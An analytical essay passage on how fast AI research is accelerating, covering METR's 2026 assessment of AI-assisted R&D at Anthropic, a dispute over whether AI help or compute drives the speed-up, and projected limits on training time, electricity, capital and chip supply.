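Since 2025, AI models have done some of the research themselves, which creates another link between hardware and methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at this. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

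Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the test results, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI was already improving fastest.

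Outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) says the public part relies largely on an index that combines many tests, like the scale Ho and Denain's team built. Such scales can mislead about changes in pace. When that team tested its method for detecting acceleration on simulated data that had none, the method detected acceleration 38% of the time. On real data, it found that the pace of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, well before AI could have been doing much research. METR's baseline begins just before that change, so the doubling METR reports comes on top of the earlier one, but the earlier one shows that progress can speed up for reasons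 other than AI doing research.

Whether AI or compute caused the speed-up matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI and not to more compute. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already done so. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the review.

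Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers have ideas, and computers run the experiments that test them, so each is of little use without the other. One model of this, which Tadepalli takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is

progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45.

If AI multiplies only labour, labour must increase 3.5-fold for progress to double. But a company whose researchers produce more ideas has good reason to buy more compute to test them. If labour and compute both double, progress also doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives about 44% for AI's direct help, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half.

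Tadepalli and METR may not disagree much about what happened. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made it useful, the growth can be credited to either the compute or AI. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

Hall and Moravec both assumed that people would develop the missing methods. If AI keeps taking over research, chips will run some of the researchers as well as their experiments, which brings claim (b) closer to the truth than it was in 2006.

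### How long spending can keep growing

More chips and longer training supplied nearly three quarters of the growth in compute, and neither can increase at this pace for very long.

Training time will probably stop growing first. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start now, or wait and use better chips and methods for a shorter run. Epoch assumes that chips improve 1.35-fold a year per dollar and methods threefold, or 4.05-fold together. Starting t years before the deadline then gives an effective amount of training proportional to

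t × 4.05^(−t),

which is greatest at t = 1 / ln 4.05 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach this length around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible. With time fixed, faster and more numerous chips would raise compute about 2.4-fold a year. Better methods bring the limit closer. If they improved sixfold a year, the best length would drop to under six months.

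Pilz and colleagues see electricity as the most worrying constraint. Each year, the leading machine's power needs doubled and its cost rose 1.9-fold. If these trends continue, the largest machine of 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They suggest that companies may have to spread a training run over several sites. So far, growth has kept up with their projection, which implies that the leading machine would grow from Colossus's 200,000 chips to the equivalent of about 640,000 by mid-2026. The largest site known to Epoch AI by then, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, matched about 700,000 H100s, with 1.1 gigawatts of power and a capital cost of $35 billion.

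Money may run short before electricity does. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would raise it from nearly $40 billion a year to about $2.6 trillion, roughly the size of Italy's economy. Revenue would have to grow almost as fast for investors to fund it.

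Factory capacity limits the growth of AI compute, as does the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025), Redwood Research guessed that AI chips used about 15% of the relevant capacity. If that use grew 1.69-fold a year, like the number of chips in leading training runs, AI would use all of the existing capacity by about the end of 2028. Further growth would then require new factories or better chips. Redwood Research expected growth in compute to slow around 2029 and progress in AI to slow perhaps two or three years later.

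Growth in new computing capacity has slowed from its peak. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs could be due to chance or a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in large numbers. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so developers have been taking a larger share of the supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use grew fourfold a year and the total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it in about three years.

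Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs may already have slowed. In mid-2026, the largest run Epoch knew of was still Grok 4, which was a year old. Larger runs may well have happened in secret. If they didn't, AI's progress that year owed more to better methods, reinforcement learning and compute used for experiments than to bigger training runs.

Nobody knows how quickly AI would improve if spending stopped growing. Genewein and colleagues expect that better hardware and methods would still cut the cost of a given piece of AI work at least fourfold each year. At fourfold, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Gundlach and colleagues are less hopeful, because progress in methods has depended on growing compute and would slow with it. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, training text and recipes together improved only 1.57-fold a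 year. Combined with a 1.5-fold yearly improvement in hardware, that gives growth of about 2.4-fold a year, nearly half of it from better chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that recent growth was about tenfold a year.
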